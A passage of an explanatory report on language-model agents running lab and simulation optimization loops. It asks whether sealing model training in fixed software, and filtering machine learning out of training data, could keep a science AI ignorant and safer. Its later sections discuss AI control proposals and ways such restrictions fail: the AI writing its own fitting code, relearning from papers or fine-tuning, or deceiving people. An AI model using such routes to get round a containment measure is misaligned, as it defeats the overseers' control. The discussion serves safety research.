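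After the third round, the team switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate. For the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, more detailed measurements and a new preprint by Olsen and colleagues describing the best recipe published so far. Performance jumped, but GPT-5 got the new tools, the preprint and the better ingredients all at once (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*), so the campaign can't show how much each one contributed.

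The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the recipe by Olsen and colleagues, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Cheaper reagents account for only about $34 of the $276 saved per gram. The rest comes from spending less on lysate and DNA per gram, because the new recipe uses less of both and yields more protein. Much of this may be due to improvements that people made to the lysate and DNA.

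GPT-5 did contribute chemical ideas. Before it saw the preprint, it proposed replacing some expensive building blocks with cheaper precursors, a change that was central to the earlier record. Buntz reports that only two of the 480 plate designs had fundamental flaws, one of them caused by a unit-conversion bug in GPT-5's code. Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the earlier record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

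Yields in the plates also predicted the final result imperfectly. Of the top six recipes, the eventual winner made the least protein in the small wells that the robots used for screening. It came first only in larger tubes, which people tested by hand.

This campaign provides little evidence about model-training skill. GPT-5 improved its recipes in the second and third rounds before it had data-analysis packages, so a loop can make progress without a separately fitted surrogate. But the campaign also tested about 24 times as many recipes as Olsen and colleagues did. Measuring what GPT-5 added would require a comparison with Bayesian optimization, or even random recipes, on the same robots and with the same ingredients. Smith and colleagues all work for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which both benefit from a favourable result.

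### Agents that train interatomic potentials

Machine learning is harder to avoid when training an interatomic potential, because the fitted model is the product. Agents have begun to run the whole process, but the evidence comes from individual demonstrations.

*MatClaw* (2026) describes an agent that trained a potential for a compound of copper, indium, phosphorus and sulfur. The agent had to select the training data by committee, as DP-GEN does. An existing potential supplied the energies and forces in place of DFT, so the task took much less computation than a real campaign.

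The agent completed this work in 45 steps, but only on its second attempt, after the researchers had changed the task description. They gave the agent a paper on active learning for the same material and told it to note how many models to train, how to explore, which arrangements to select and when to stop. These decisions are a large part of designing such a loop. The agent could carry out a published method that people had found for it.

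*Lang2MLIP* (2026) splits the work between one agent that makes decisions and others that carry them out. In one recorded run, the agents generated 3,312 training arrangements, trained a potential from scratch for 1,237 passes through the data, and tested it in simulations between 300 and 1,000 K. They judged its stability "excellent" because the energies stayed bounded and no structure collapsed. Stability is a useful check, but a stable potential can still have the wrong energy barriers or lack a minimum for an important defect.

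Neither demonstration establishes a success rate, which would require repeated runs on a range of materials, with DFT checks that the agent did not choose and a count of how often people had to step in.

### Which experiment would show whether the skill is needed

These results show that capable agents use model-training skill when they have it, but they don't show that a loop requires it. The agent in the Livermore study matched target 1 without running any fitting code. But its ability to replace a straight line with a better curve probably helped with target 3, where the unsupervised optimizer got stuck.

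An *ablation* removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributed. The useful one here would keep the agent, the starting experiments and the budget the same, and change only what the agent may do with the learner:

1. The optimizer runs alone.
2. The agent proposes experiments without an optimizer or any code.
3. The agent can call a fixed optimizer and overrule its suggestions, but can't see or change its settings.
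4. The agent can also change the optimizer's settings.
5. The agent can write its own fitting code.

If version 3 did as well as versions 4 and 5, letting the agent adjust or design the learner would have added nothing on those tasks. If version 3 also beat version 1, the agent's other knowledge would still have helped. The comparison by Müller and colleagues covers part of this range, but even the agent that could not write code could set up the optimizer.

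An agent without the tools still has its knowledge, however, so in version 3 an agent that understands Gaussian processes could still suspect that the optimizer was overconfident and overrule it. To isolate the effect of that knowledge, a second comparison would have to give version 3 to two agents with similar scientific ability, only one of which knows how models are trained. This is harder to arrange, because removing that knowledge from a language model might also damage its grasp of statistics.

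The tasks would also need planted faults, such as a length scale that is far too long, a drifting plate reader or failed measurements recorded as terrible results. Without them, a supervisor would have little to do, and an agent lacking the skill would look better than it is. Some runs should use shuffled results, as Gupta and colleagues did, to check that the agents learn from the data.

The first comparison would be practical on a system like the one at Livermore. Running all five versions on ten targets would take 50 campaigns, or about 200 hours of robot time. The language-model fees would total less than $300, at the Livermore study's average of about $7 per agent campaign.

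## Sealing the model training inside fixed software

A science AI that knows nothing about training could be designed like the agent in the third version of that comparison, which can call an optimizer but can't see or change its settings. The AI would describe its problem in terms of chemistry or physics. A *fixed learner*, whose code and settings the AI can't read or change, would fit the model and return predictions, uncertainties and proposals. People or a separate system would maintain the learner.

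The closest existing software to a sealed learner is probably BO-MCP, the optimization service behind La Agente Óptima. Müller and colleagues built it so that chemists wouldn't have to program, not to hide anything from the agent, but it already has much of what a sealed learner would need.

### The interface for the dye loop

In the green dye campaign, the AI would send the learner:

- the four liquids, the total of ten units and the limit of five units per liquid
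- the goal of the smallest colour distance, the tolerance of 1.1 and the budget of 24 recipes
- the number of recipes per batch
- for each recipe, what the robot actually mixed, the measured distance, and a status such as "valid", "mixing failed", "reading failed" or "cancelled"
- repeated measurements of the same recipe
- relevant knowledge about dyes, for example that red is unlikely to help

The learner would return:

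- the next three recipes
- a predicted distance for each, with a range that should contain the result nine times in ten
- whether each recipe scored well because of its predicted result or because the model has few results near it
- warnings in plain words, for example that results keep falling outside the predicted ranges

The learner would contain the kernel, the noise setting, the acquisition function and the code. The AI can provide the information for some of these settings in laboratory terms. It can send repeated measurements instead of a noise variance. If it knows that yields change noticeably over about 50 °C, the learner can turn that into a starting value for the length scale.

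The learner could also check the goal before the campaign starts. In the green campaign, a second reading of the target mixture could have shown that a tolerance of 1.1 was probably tighter than the measurement allowed.

The status labels would prevent the error in the droplet campaign, where failed readings entered the model as the worst possible angle. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend recording failed syntheses, failed measurements, safety shutdowns and cancelled runs separately. A chemist can assign these labels without knowing how the learner treats each one.

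The fixed software should also enforce the budget. When Müller and colleagues had eight language models set up the optimizer, seven of the 48 runs did not keep to the budget of exactly 60 experiments.

BO-MCP has 22 tools for this kind of exchange. Three set up a campaign, three handle suggestions, two accept results and four report on the state of the model and the server. The others search old records, pause or resume a campaign, and find earlier campaigns to learn from. BO-MCP also reports the acquisition function's name and, with one of its two optimization packages, the kernel's length scales. A sealed version would have to leave these out or translate them.

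### The interface for an on-the-fly simulation

A science AI studying silver iodide, the ion conductor from the FLARE test, would send:

- the starting structure, the temperatures and the length of the run
- the version of DFT and its settings
- the property it wants, such as how fast silver ions move, and the accuracy it needs
- events that matter, such as a change of crystal structure
- a limit on the number of DFT calculations
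- any arrangements of atoms that look wrong and need a DFT check

The learner would return the simulated motion, the times when it called DFT and the force errors found in random audits. It would also supply the finished potential as a file that the AI can run but not open, and issue a warning whenever a later simulation leaves the range of the training data.

Model training is easier to keep sealed in a simulation than in the laboratory. A science AI could review and reject each dye recipe, but a simulation involves about a million decisions per simulated nanosecond, so the AI can intervene only between runs.

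The accuracy request is harder to translate. The learner can control force errors, but Kang and colleagues found that a force tolerance does not determine the error in the energy, let alone in a diffusion rate. The learner could train a second potential and compare the diffusion rates that the two predict, but this would roughly double the training computation and still miss any error the potentials share.

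### What existing software leaves to the user

BoTorch and Ax are general optimization packages for programmers. They can handle constraints, mixed types of variables and parallel experiments, but Müller and colleagues note that connecting such a package to a laboratory and maintaining the campaign usually takes programming and optimization expertise. BO-MCP adds rules that make some of the choices automatically. With BoTorch, these are:

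| Situation | What BO-MCP does |
|---|---|
| Too few results to fit a model | Spreads experiments evenly over the search space |
| One goal, fewer than 20 variables | Fits one Gaussian process and uses a form of expected improvement that allows for noise |
| One goal, 20 or more variables | Does the same, but searches only a limited region at a time |
| Several goals | Fits one Gaussian process per goal and looks for the Pareto front |

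BO-MCP rejects, with an explanation, any request for an advanced method that these rules don't cover, instead of quietly using a simpler one. This is useful in a sealed learner because the AI could not detect the substitution itself.

**BayBE** is BO-MCP's default package and comes closer to a fixed learner. In the source code of BayBE, a request for new experiments includes:

- the search space
- the objective
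- the measurements so far
- any experiments still running
- the batch size

A chemist can provide all of these. The user can also set the kernel, the noise assumptions and the criterion for fitting the model, or leave them at their defaults. BayBE's documentation describes the default Gaussian process as a "solid, well-tested choice" for many problems, but warns that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution".

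Users may still need to know something about the model. BayBE, for example, shows an error message when a user combines continuous variables with a surrogate that can't supply gradients, the slopes that guide the search for the best candidate. A user who has never heard of a surrogate could not act on that message. The default Gaussian process should avoid this error.

**VASP** needs even less to start training. According to the VASP Wiki's *ML_LMLFF* page, a single switch turns on machine learning, and the program then trains a potential during the simulation unless the user chooses another mode. Besides the material, the temperatures and the DFT settings, the user still decides:

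- whether to start from scratch or supply a file of earlier training data
- whether to train during a simulation, select new training data from stored structures, or refit a finished potential so that it runs faster
- whether to set the error threshold by hand or leave it to the program, which may reuse thresholds stored with earlier data

The VASP Wiki's *ML_MODE* page warns that in the mode that selects data from stored structures, VASP makes no error, force or stress predictions at the end and writes zeros instead. An AI that didn't know this could mistake the zeros for a perfect fit. A wrapper around VASP could replace the zeros with "not calculated".

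VASP also writes a log of its settings and learning progress, which the VASP Wiki's *ML_LOGFILE* page describes as human-readable, but recognizing a bad trend in it takes supervisory skill. SPARC, another DFT program, also starts on-the-fly training with a single flag, though SPARC-X-API refers users to a long list of further parameters.

DP-GEN leaves more design choices to the user, including the number of models and the stopping rule, which the MatClaw agent had to take from a published paper.

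Newer workflows package more of this work. *aims-PAX* (2025) describes one that can start from a general pretrained potential. On a flexible peptide and a perovskite crystal, it cut the number of reference calculations by up to a factor of 100 and made each active-learning cycle more than 20 times faster. Two materials are too few to show that its settings would suit others.

### How well defaults work across tasks

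Default settings seem good enough for many routine problems, but they aren't reliable for every problem. In tests by Müller and colleagues, all three versions of the agent that used the ready-made optimizer did well on the reaction task, but their scores on the Ackley function differed widely. All three used the same optimization service, so much of the difference must have come from how they set up and ran the campaign.

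Results also varied with the language model that set up the optimizer. Across eight models, average final yields on the reaction task ranged from 73% to 100%, although some averages cover only one or two usable runs. A fixed learner would therefore need a fixed setup procedure as well as a fixed fitting routine.

Two results are also evidence against a single default. In the Prior Labs study, the best kernel for some materials was the worst for another task, and the Livermore dye campaign got stuck with BoTorch's default settings.

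For interatomic potentials, fixing the model type may reduce efficiency more than accuracy. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a comparison of four model types on the same DFT data for six elements. All four came close to DFT accuracy, but they differed substantially in how much training data they needed and how fast they ran.

VASP's developers caution on the VASP Wiki's *Best practices for machine-learned force fields* page that users have not yet applied the method to many systems, and they recommend "rigorous monitoring". The wiki's *Machine learning force field calculations* page covers basic use and refers readers elsewhere for advice on tuning.

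### A new kind of problem

A fixed learner can choose its model by the type of variable. The R package mlr3mbo, according to its help page *default_surrogate*, fits a Gaussian process when every variable is numeric and a random forest when some are categorical. If the model fails with an error, the software substitutes a forest of ten trees. This keeps a campaign from crashing, but it doesn't protect against a model that fits without an error and predicts badly.

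Molecules need a different measure of similarity. BoFire's user guide on surrogates recommends a Gaussian process with Tanimoto similarity for molecules represented as lists of structural features. This measure divides the number of features two molecules share by the number that appear in either one. If two molecules have eight features each and share six, they have ten distinct features between them, so their similarity is 0.6.

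Someone still has to decide which features to use. BO-MCP offers about three dozen ways to encode molecules and by default calculates about 1,800 descriptors per molecule. Extra descriptors can help one search and hurt another, as Hu and colleagues found with alloys.

The AI could use physics to supply some of the missing information. For example, if atoms diffuse with an activation energy of 200 kJ/mol during a heat treatment, one hour at 800 K allows about as much diffusion as ten minutes at 850 K. A standard kernel that compares raw temperatures and times would treat these as quite different experiments. If the AI sends the amount of diffusion as an extra variable, the learner can treat them as similar.

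Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for nickel-titanium heat treatments that built this kind of relation into the kernel. The search came close to the theoretical maximum of the target property in about 15 iterations, while standard Bayesian optimization had not reached it after 30.

The AI could also send a rough law, which the learner would use as the prior mean. The model becomes

*y*(*x*) = *m*<sub>phys</sub>(*x*) + *g*(*x*) + noise

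where *m*<sub>phys</sub> is the law and the Gaussian process *g* learns only the deviations from it. One team used this method to grow semiconductor films of indium, gallium, arsenic and phosphorus, assuming that two of the elements enter the film in proportion to their gas flows. The team started with six films whose band gaps corresponded to wavelengths of 1,120 to 1,163 nanometres. The first film that the model proposed reached 1,175, within the target range of 1,170 to 1,190.

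Even a vague preference can help. When Wakabayashi's group grew films of lanthanum aluminate, they multiplied the expected improvement by a weight that favoured equal amounts of lanthanum and aluminium. The search needed 15 growth runs, compared with 43 without the weight. The weight never fell to zero, so the search could still reach the best recipe, which lay slightly outside the preferred range. This method suits a sealed learner particularly well because it changes only the scores, not the fitted model.

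If the assumed physics is wrong, however, the model can make wrong predictions with high confidence. Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise comparing any such model with a simpler one. A fixed learner could do this automatically by refitting both models after every result and tracking which better predicts the next. Refitting takes seconds, but the first few results may not be enough to decide between the models.

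If neither model predicts well, a specialist has to design a new one. The alternative is to limit the AI to problem types that the learner's developers have already tested. That keeps the loop fast but excludes some of the most original research. Early self-driving laboratories have a similar limitation. According to Lee and colleagues, they often work in narrow domains and depend on handmade features and rules.

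### Bad chemistry or a bad fit

When a proposed experiment fails, the AI has to determine whether the problem lies in the chemistry, the measurement or the model. Laboratory knowledge is often enough to diagnose the first two. The first experiment in La Agente Óptima's flow-chemistry campaign returned a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant that no product formed or that the software failed to detect it. The operator prompted the agent to examine the raw spectrum, where it found a strong signal from another compound but no peak where the product should have been, so probably no product had formed.

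In another campaign, the agent used quantum-chemical calculations to search for cobalt catalysts, and eight of the 14 evaluations failed. The agent traced most of the failures to calculations that had not reached a stable molecular shape, and it recommended better starting structures instead of more optimization. Neither diagnosis required knowing how the surrogate learns.

Fixed tests can cover much of the rest. The flow-chemistry software was set to stop after five consecutive runs with zero yield or no detectable peak, since that would suggest a broken instrument. Control samples, repeated recipes and a count of results outside the predicted ranges can distinguish between drift, noise and a poor model fit. Running a control after every ten experiments takes about a tenth of the robot's time.

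Some of these tests are available only with certain packages inside the learner. With BoTorch, BO-MCP can leave out each result in turn and test how well a model trained on the rest predicts it. BayBE, the default, does not offer this check. A sealed learner would need to include it, because the AI could not add it.

A potential can pass every test in the software and still get the chemistry wrong. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study of a liquid battery electrolyte in which two types of potential wrongly predicted that lithium ions would pair up. The initial training had seemed sufficient for both, but correcting the error took several more rounds of active learning.

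A science AI that knows electrolytes might notice the pairs even if it knows nothing about training, so the interface should let it send suspicious arrangements for DFT checks. The learner could add the results to its data and retrain without explaining the training to the science AI. If the pairs persisted, a specialist would have to step in, and the simulation would have to wait or continue with a potential known to be wrong.

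### Changing the model mid-campaign

A fixed learner can handle most of the changes that La Agente Óptima made during its campaigns, because they altered the problem rather than the learning method. In a computer search for laser materials, the agent began with 360 candidate molecules. After 16 successful evaluations, it expanded the list to 2,592, choosing new fragments chemically similar to those in the best molecules so far. BO-MCP could then refit its Gaussian process to the old results over the larger search space, so the agent needed chemical knowledge to choose the fragments but no skill in refitting the model.

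Drift can require a change to the model itself. For example, a metal source in a film-growing chamber may gradually run out, so that the same settings produce a different film each week. Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest that if such a condition reliably affects the results, the model can include it as an input without letting the optimizer choose its value. A fixed learner could accept such inputs, and the AI would then only have to report how long the source had been in use.

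Other changes, such as replacing the kernel or recalibrating the uncertainty after fine-tuning, need someone who understands the fit. Leaving them out may reduce performance. Müller and colleagues cite a study by Brunzema and colleagues in which an agent could reconfigure the optimizer during a campaign. On reaction-optimization benchmarks, the agent and optimizer together did better than either a language model or standard Bayesian optimization alone. However, all the tests used artificial functions, so the benefit in a real laboratory is unknown.

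A second AI, rather than a person, could supervise the learner. It would understand model training but see only anonymous inputs and results. The Livermore dye study suggests that this could work. In that study, Claude Opus 5 checked and corrected its own fits without knowing that the problem concerned colour, and it cost far less than a specialist's time would. But the supervisor would have the model-training skill that the science AI lacks, so only part of the system would be restricted.

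### An AI that can write code

Sealing the training inside fixed software largely fails if the AI can write and run its own code. The agent that wrote its own Bayesian optimizer needed only about two minutes per run, which shows how easily a capable programmer can build a new learner. Blocking machine-learning libraries would help little, because a small Gaussian process needs only ordinary matrix arithmetic. An AI with code access would stay within the fixed learner only if it didn't know how to build another or if something else stopped it.

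Removing code access closes this gap more reliably. A fixed program could do the bookkeeping that the agent without code had to do by hand, sending each proposal to the robot and each result to the learner. The AI would be called only when something needed a decision. This would probably recover some of the performance lost without code, though nobody has tested it.

The larger drawback is that the AI could handle fewer tasks. La Agente Óptima used custom analysis to rule out a hidden product peak in the flow-chemistry spectrum, and it repaired its own evaluation program during the laser search. An AI that could not write code would need ready-made tools for these jobs, and would have to ask a person for help with any fault the developers had not foreseen.

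A compromise is to let the AI write code but have people or software review it before it runs. Software would have trouble telling forbidden training from ordinary science, because fitting a rate law and fitting a surrogate model both adjust parameters to reduce an error. People would tell them apart more reliably, but their review could easily take longer than the experiment.

### The cost of human maintenance

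How much work is lost while waiting for a specialist depends on how fast the loop runs. PoLARIS tested about ten droplets an hour, so a one-day wait would mean about 240 fewer experiments, twice as many as in its whole 12-hour campaign. SAMPLE needed nine hours per round, so it would lose fewer than three rounds in the same time. A paused simulation loses computing time but no materials, whereas a laboratory's reagents may age during the wait.

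A fast laboratory could avoid some of this delay by choosing a fallback in advance. When a warning appears, the learner could switch to repeats, control samples or evenly spread experiments until the specialist answers. These would be less efficient than those a good model would propose, but they would help the specialist find the fault.

Routine maintenance should take less work per laboratory because many laboratories can share it. One team can test a new version of BayBE or BO-MCP for all its users, just as VASP's developers do for theirs. But updates can change the commands users depend on. For example, the VASP Wiki gives different settings for versions before 6.4.0. A sealed interface would have to keep its commands stable, since an AI with no knowledge of model training might not notice that an old instruction now does something else.

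Published campaigns give little idea of how many specialist hours this would take. Operators sent La Agente Óptima 11 messages during the droplet campaign, which lasted less than three hours, and 47 during the laser search, which lasted nearly four days. These counts include approvals and scientific decisions, so they don't measure the work of maintaining the learner. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend that papers report manual interventions and elapsed time as well as the number of experiments. If papers also separated work on the model from work on the chemistry and the machines, laboratories could estimate how much specialist time a sealed learner would require.

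## What ignorance of machine learning would and would not protect against

Sealing the learner takes specialist time and reduces performance somewhat, so it makes sense only if an AI without machine-learning knowledge is safer than one with it. The best-known proposals for restricted AI mostly involve withholding knowledge of minds, stopping the AI from rebuilding itself, or keeping AI development in separate systems. They don't quite include the claim that ignorance of machine learning makes an AI safer, and all of them allow a good deal of machine learning.

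### What each proposal would withhold

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes STEM AI as a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it never considers anything else. The main purpose is to keep it from modelling humans, because a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much worse at deceiving people. Hubinger does not explicitly exclude machine learning, and since much of it is mathematics and engineering, a STEM AI could apparently study it.

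Hubinger warns that a model that works only on permitted problems could still create other models that work on forbidden ones, which is a direct concern for closed loops. A Gaussian process fitted to dye recipes poses no such risk, but a large network that the AI trains on data it selects might.

The behaviorist genie is an idea from Arbital, a website where the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited orders from people, and Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one that may not model minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. The restriction covers humans, including the AI's programmers, as well as other AIs and the AI itself. One of its five aims is to make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". Others include preventing the AI from manipulating its programmers and from simulating people so closely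 that the simulations might count as people.

Such a genie could still have what Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls "great material understanding", perhaps enough to invent nanotechnology. It could presumably also fit and supervise an interatomic potential, which is not a mind in any ordinary sense. The restriction would start to matter somewhere between an interatomic potential and a large language model, but it is hard to say where. A commenter on the genie page doubts the idea, arguing that people would hardly accept such a large loss of usefulness, and that an AI that becomes dangerous once it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault that will show up in some other way.

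Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that runs on algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself, while people continuously monitor its work. Such an AI gives up any gains from self-improvement, but it can keep all its knowledge of machine learning.

Refitting a surrogate would probably not break this rule. One commenter on the article accepts that a neural network adjusting its weights could count as "improving itself", but notes that people still understand the algorithm afterwards. Another asks where to place an AI that keeps finding better input features and retraining itself on them, and a loop that redesigns its own surrogate raises a similar question. According to the article, a ban on self-modification may also not be enough, because an AI might build outside tools instead, just as people built calculators when they could not rewire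 their brains for arithmetic.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes dividing advanced AI into services. A service that translates text or designs aircraft parts would not need the means to develop AI. Separate development services would build it, using far more data and computing power than it needs in operation, and people could test it thoroughly before release. Drexler argues that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, so the aircraft service could know a great deal about machine learning and still lack the means to develop AI.

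That separation is awkward in a closed loop, where a model may need refitting every few minutes. Keeping it would require a separate fitting service, much like the fixed learner. The table lists what each kind of AI could do, as inferred from these descriptions.

| Proposal | Fit a surrogate to reaction data | Learn how neural networks train | Build another general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Yes | Apparently | Not if the transparency tools work |
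| Behaviorist genie | Yes | In outline, but not in detail where the network counts as a mind | Not if that takes a detailed model of an AI mind |
| Known-algorithm agent | Yes, with a known algorithm | Yes | Not if people notice the attempt |
| Drexler's science service | Through a separate fitting service | Yes | No, only development services could |

Ignorance of machine learning would therefore supplement the other restrictions rather than replace them. It would not protect against manipulation, for example, since a system can deceive people without knowing how it was trained.

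Ignorance of machine learning also would not stop a science AI from speeding up AI development indirectly. Hubinger warns that technology from a STEM AI might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any safer. For example, a materials AI with no knowledge of neural networks could discover a better material for computer chips. He adds that a STEM AI could not help with alignment research, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans. An AI ignorant of machine learning would have the same drawback, because most alignment research concerns trained models.

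### The same optimizer can tune a neural network

The strongest reason to think that closed loops make the restriction pointless is that Bayesian optimization works the same way on any problem. The software needs a list of variables, their allowed ranges and a number to improve. It can vary temperature and catalyst amount to improve a reaction's yield, or learning rate and number of layers to improve a neural network's accuracy on test images. Engineers call these network settings *hyperparameters* because someone has to fix them before the network learns its weights.

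This use is well established. In 2012, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams used a Gaussian process to tune a three-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), the tuning cut the test error by 3% compared with the best settings then known, which a human expert had chosen. Drexler lists automated hyperparameter search among the parts of AI research that software had taken over by 2019.

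The most famous case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that tuning before the 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol raised the program's win rate against its untuned version from 50% to 66.5%, and that the tuned version played in the match.

The loop had the same parts as a laboratory campaign. Each experiment was a set of 50 games against a fixed version of AlphaGo, and the objective was the share of games won. A Gaussian process modelled the win rate, and expected improvement chose the next settings, usually three to ten at a time. The software was a modified version of a program from the 2012 work.

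The team could even calculate the noise. A win rate *p* measured over *N* games has a standard error of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* )

which is about 7 percentage points for an even match over 50 games. Playing 1,000 games would reduce it to 1.6 points. The team had tried that earlier, varying one setting at a time, and each value took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors. With Bayesian optimization they could accept noisier results, because they gave the model the noise level of each one and it combined results from similar settings.

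The best settings were very different from those people had found by hand. Many depended on one another, so adjusting them one at a time, or sometimes even in pairs, could not have reached the same combination.

AlphaGo is weaker evidence than it first appears, however, because Chen and colleagues used the optimizer to tune how the program searched through possible moves and used its neural networks during a game. They did not use it to train the networks, since they already had fairly reliable ways of doing that. The 66.5% figure matches their result for a formula that divided thinking time among the moves, compared with a fixed 30 seconds per move. Tuning the search settings in two earlier versions had given win rates of 63.2% and 64.4%.

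The optimizer did affect training indirectly. AlphaGo's networks learned from games between fast versions of the program that took about a quarter of a second per move. Bayesian optimization made four key versions of these fast players stronger by 129 to 300 points on the Elo rating scale, where a player with a 300-point advantage is expected to win about 85% of games. Better players produced better training data, so a method that a chemist could use unchanged helped improve a neural network. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that DeepMind also used Bayesian optimization to set hyperparameters for AlphaGo Zero, a later version, but does not specify which ones.

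A user could have a science AI tune a language model by presenting the task as an anonymous problem, as the Livermore study did with dyes. Ignorance of machine learning therefore does not protect against a person who wants to use the AI for it. That person would gain little, though, because good optimizers are already free to download.

### Overfitting is a scientific idea too

The argument from shared tools also applies to shared concepts. A supervisor of a closed loop needs to understand overfitting, which means fitting noise in the data as if it were a real pattern, and distribution shift, which occurs when a model is applied to cases unlike those it learned from. Both are among the first things an engineer would check if a large neural network performed badly.

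Overfitting and distribution shift are also ordinary scientific concerns. Overfitting was one of the objections to the A-Lab's X-ray analysis, and a chemist worries about distribution shift when using a rate law outside the temperature range in which it was measured. Removing these ideas from an AI would make it a worse chemist, but keeping them leaves it with part of the knowledge it would need to diagnose a language model.

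### How far a small fit is from a frontier model

The main reply is that the AI would still lack almost everything else. Fitting a Gaussian process to 50 experiments means solving a system of 50 linear equations, which takes roughly 40,000 arithmetic operations. Trying 1,000 combinations of kernel settings takes about 40 million operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

For comparison, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training one model took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, more than 500 trillion times as many as the Gaussian process needed. They say their models were not competitive with others of the same size, let alone with the best available.

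Besides computing power, training a large language model requires someone to collect and clean the text, keep thousands of processors working together, and notice when training becomes unstable. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, filtering the training text alone took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. A campaign with 50 reactions involves none of this work, so an AI could become excellent at such campaigns without learning how to do it.

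The AlphaGo work also supports this reply. The optimizer adjusted a handful of numbers in a program whose networks and search method people had designed. When two settings in one formula proved strongly dependent on each other, Chen and colleagues studied the pattern, rewrote the formula and tuned it again. The optimizer made a skilled team more effective but could not have replaced it. Drexler likewise expected that, "for some time to come", automated searches would depend on people to define what to search. That expectation is less certain now that language-model agents can set up searches and write their own fitting code, but those agents have the machine-learning knowledge that the restriction would remove.

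How much the reply matters depends on what else the AI has access to. Without a large computer, an AI cannot train a frontier model however much it knows, and a laboratory can deny it the computer without making it ignorant. If the AI can get large amounts of computing power, or advise people who have it, its knowledge matters much more. The restriction would add the most protection in those cases, provided developers can make an AI ignorant and keep it so.

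### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to make an AI ignorant of a subject in two main ways. They can remove the subject from the training text, or they can train a finished model to forget it, which researchers call *unlearning*. Ignorance produced by the first method seems to last longer.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Their software flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a second, more sophisticated filter for the last stage of training and returned harmless documents to the data.

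The filtered models did much worse on the weapons-related questions and showed no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after training.

Other results are less encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for models with up to a billion parameters. The largest filtered model then needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text, the length of a short book, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

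The two studies' results probably differ so much partly because they measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specialized facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next word in medical papers, which may depend largely on common vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller and trained on much less text, so the unfiltered model's performance was easier to match.

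Glarou and Jaggi made the ignorance more durable by adjusting the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of its original training text. A popular unlearning method, applied after training, raised the requirement only to 150,000 tokens.

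Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities, and it became more effective as models grew. In their largest models, it slowed progress on medicine as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 7,000. For a science AI, a token filter might keep the chemistry in a paper and remove the paragraph about the surrogate model. Deleting every paper that mentions machine learning would also remove much of recent materials science.

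### Would it work for machine learning?

Published attempts to remove knowledge of machine learning itself are hard to find. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and hazardous content as the main motives for unlearning research, and machine learning does not obviously belong to any of them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a somewhat related paper on outdated programming commands, stresses that the choice of examples to forget largely determines what a method should remove. Anyone choosing those examples for machine learning would first have to decide whether the subject includes rate laws and calibration lines.

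Machine learning may be harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents. The details of how to train very large models may fit that description, but the general idea of adjusting a model to reduce its errors appears throughout statistics, physics and engineering.

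Restoring machine-learning knowledge would also be easier, because anyone can download textbooks, code and lecture notes for free. In the weapons case, O'Brien and colleagues hope that the difficulty of collecting good data will hold attackers back, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the weapons-related dataset and tests they used.

The most serious obstacle to keeping a science AI ignorant of machine learning is that it has to read scientific papers. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An AI that searches the chemical literature will soon find papers that explain Gaussian processes, and may find some that explain neural networks. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic, stopped the models from using such passages, but no combination of safeguards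 withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. Keeping the AI ignorant would therefore require filtering its library as well as its training data.

### What else the AI would lose

Evidence on neighbouring subjects gives some idea of how much one kind of knowledge depends on another. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much less likely their models were to give the correct answer when medicine was removed from the training data. The table shows how much the billion-parameter model's error increased compared with a model trained on everything.

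| Subject | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 4.09 |
| Biology | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| General knowledge | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Filtering alone did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, although the researchers wanted to keep biology. Adding suppression more than tripled the damage to medicine but increased the damage to biology by only about a third, so better methods may separate neighbouring subjects more cleanly.

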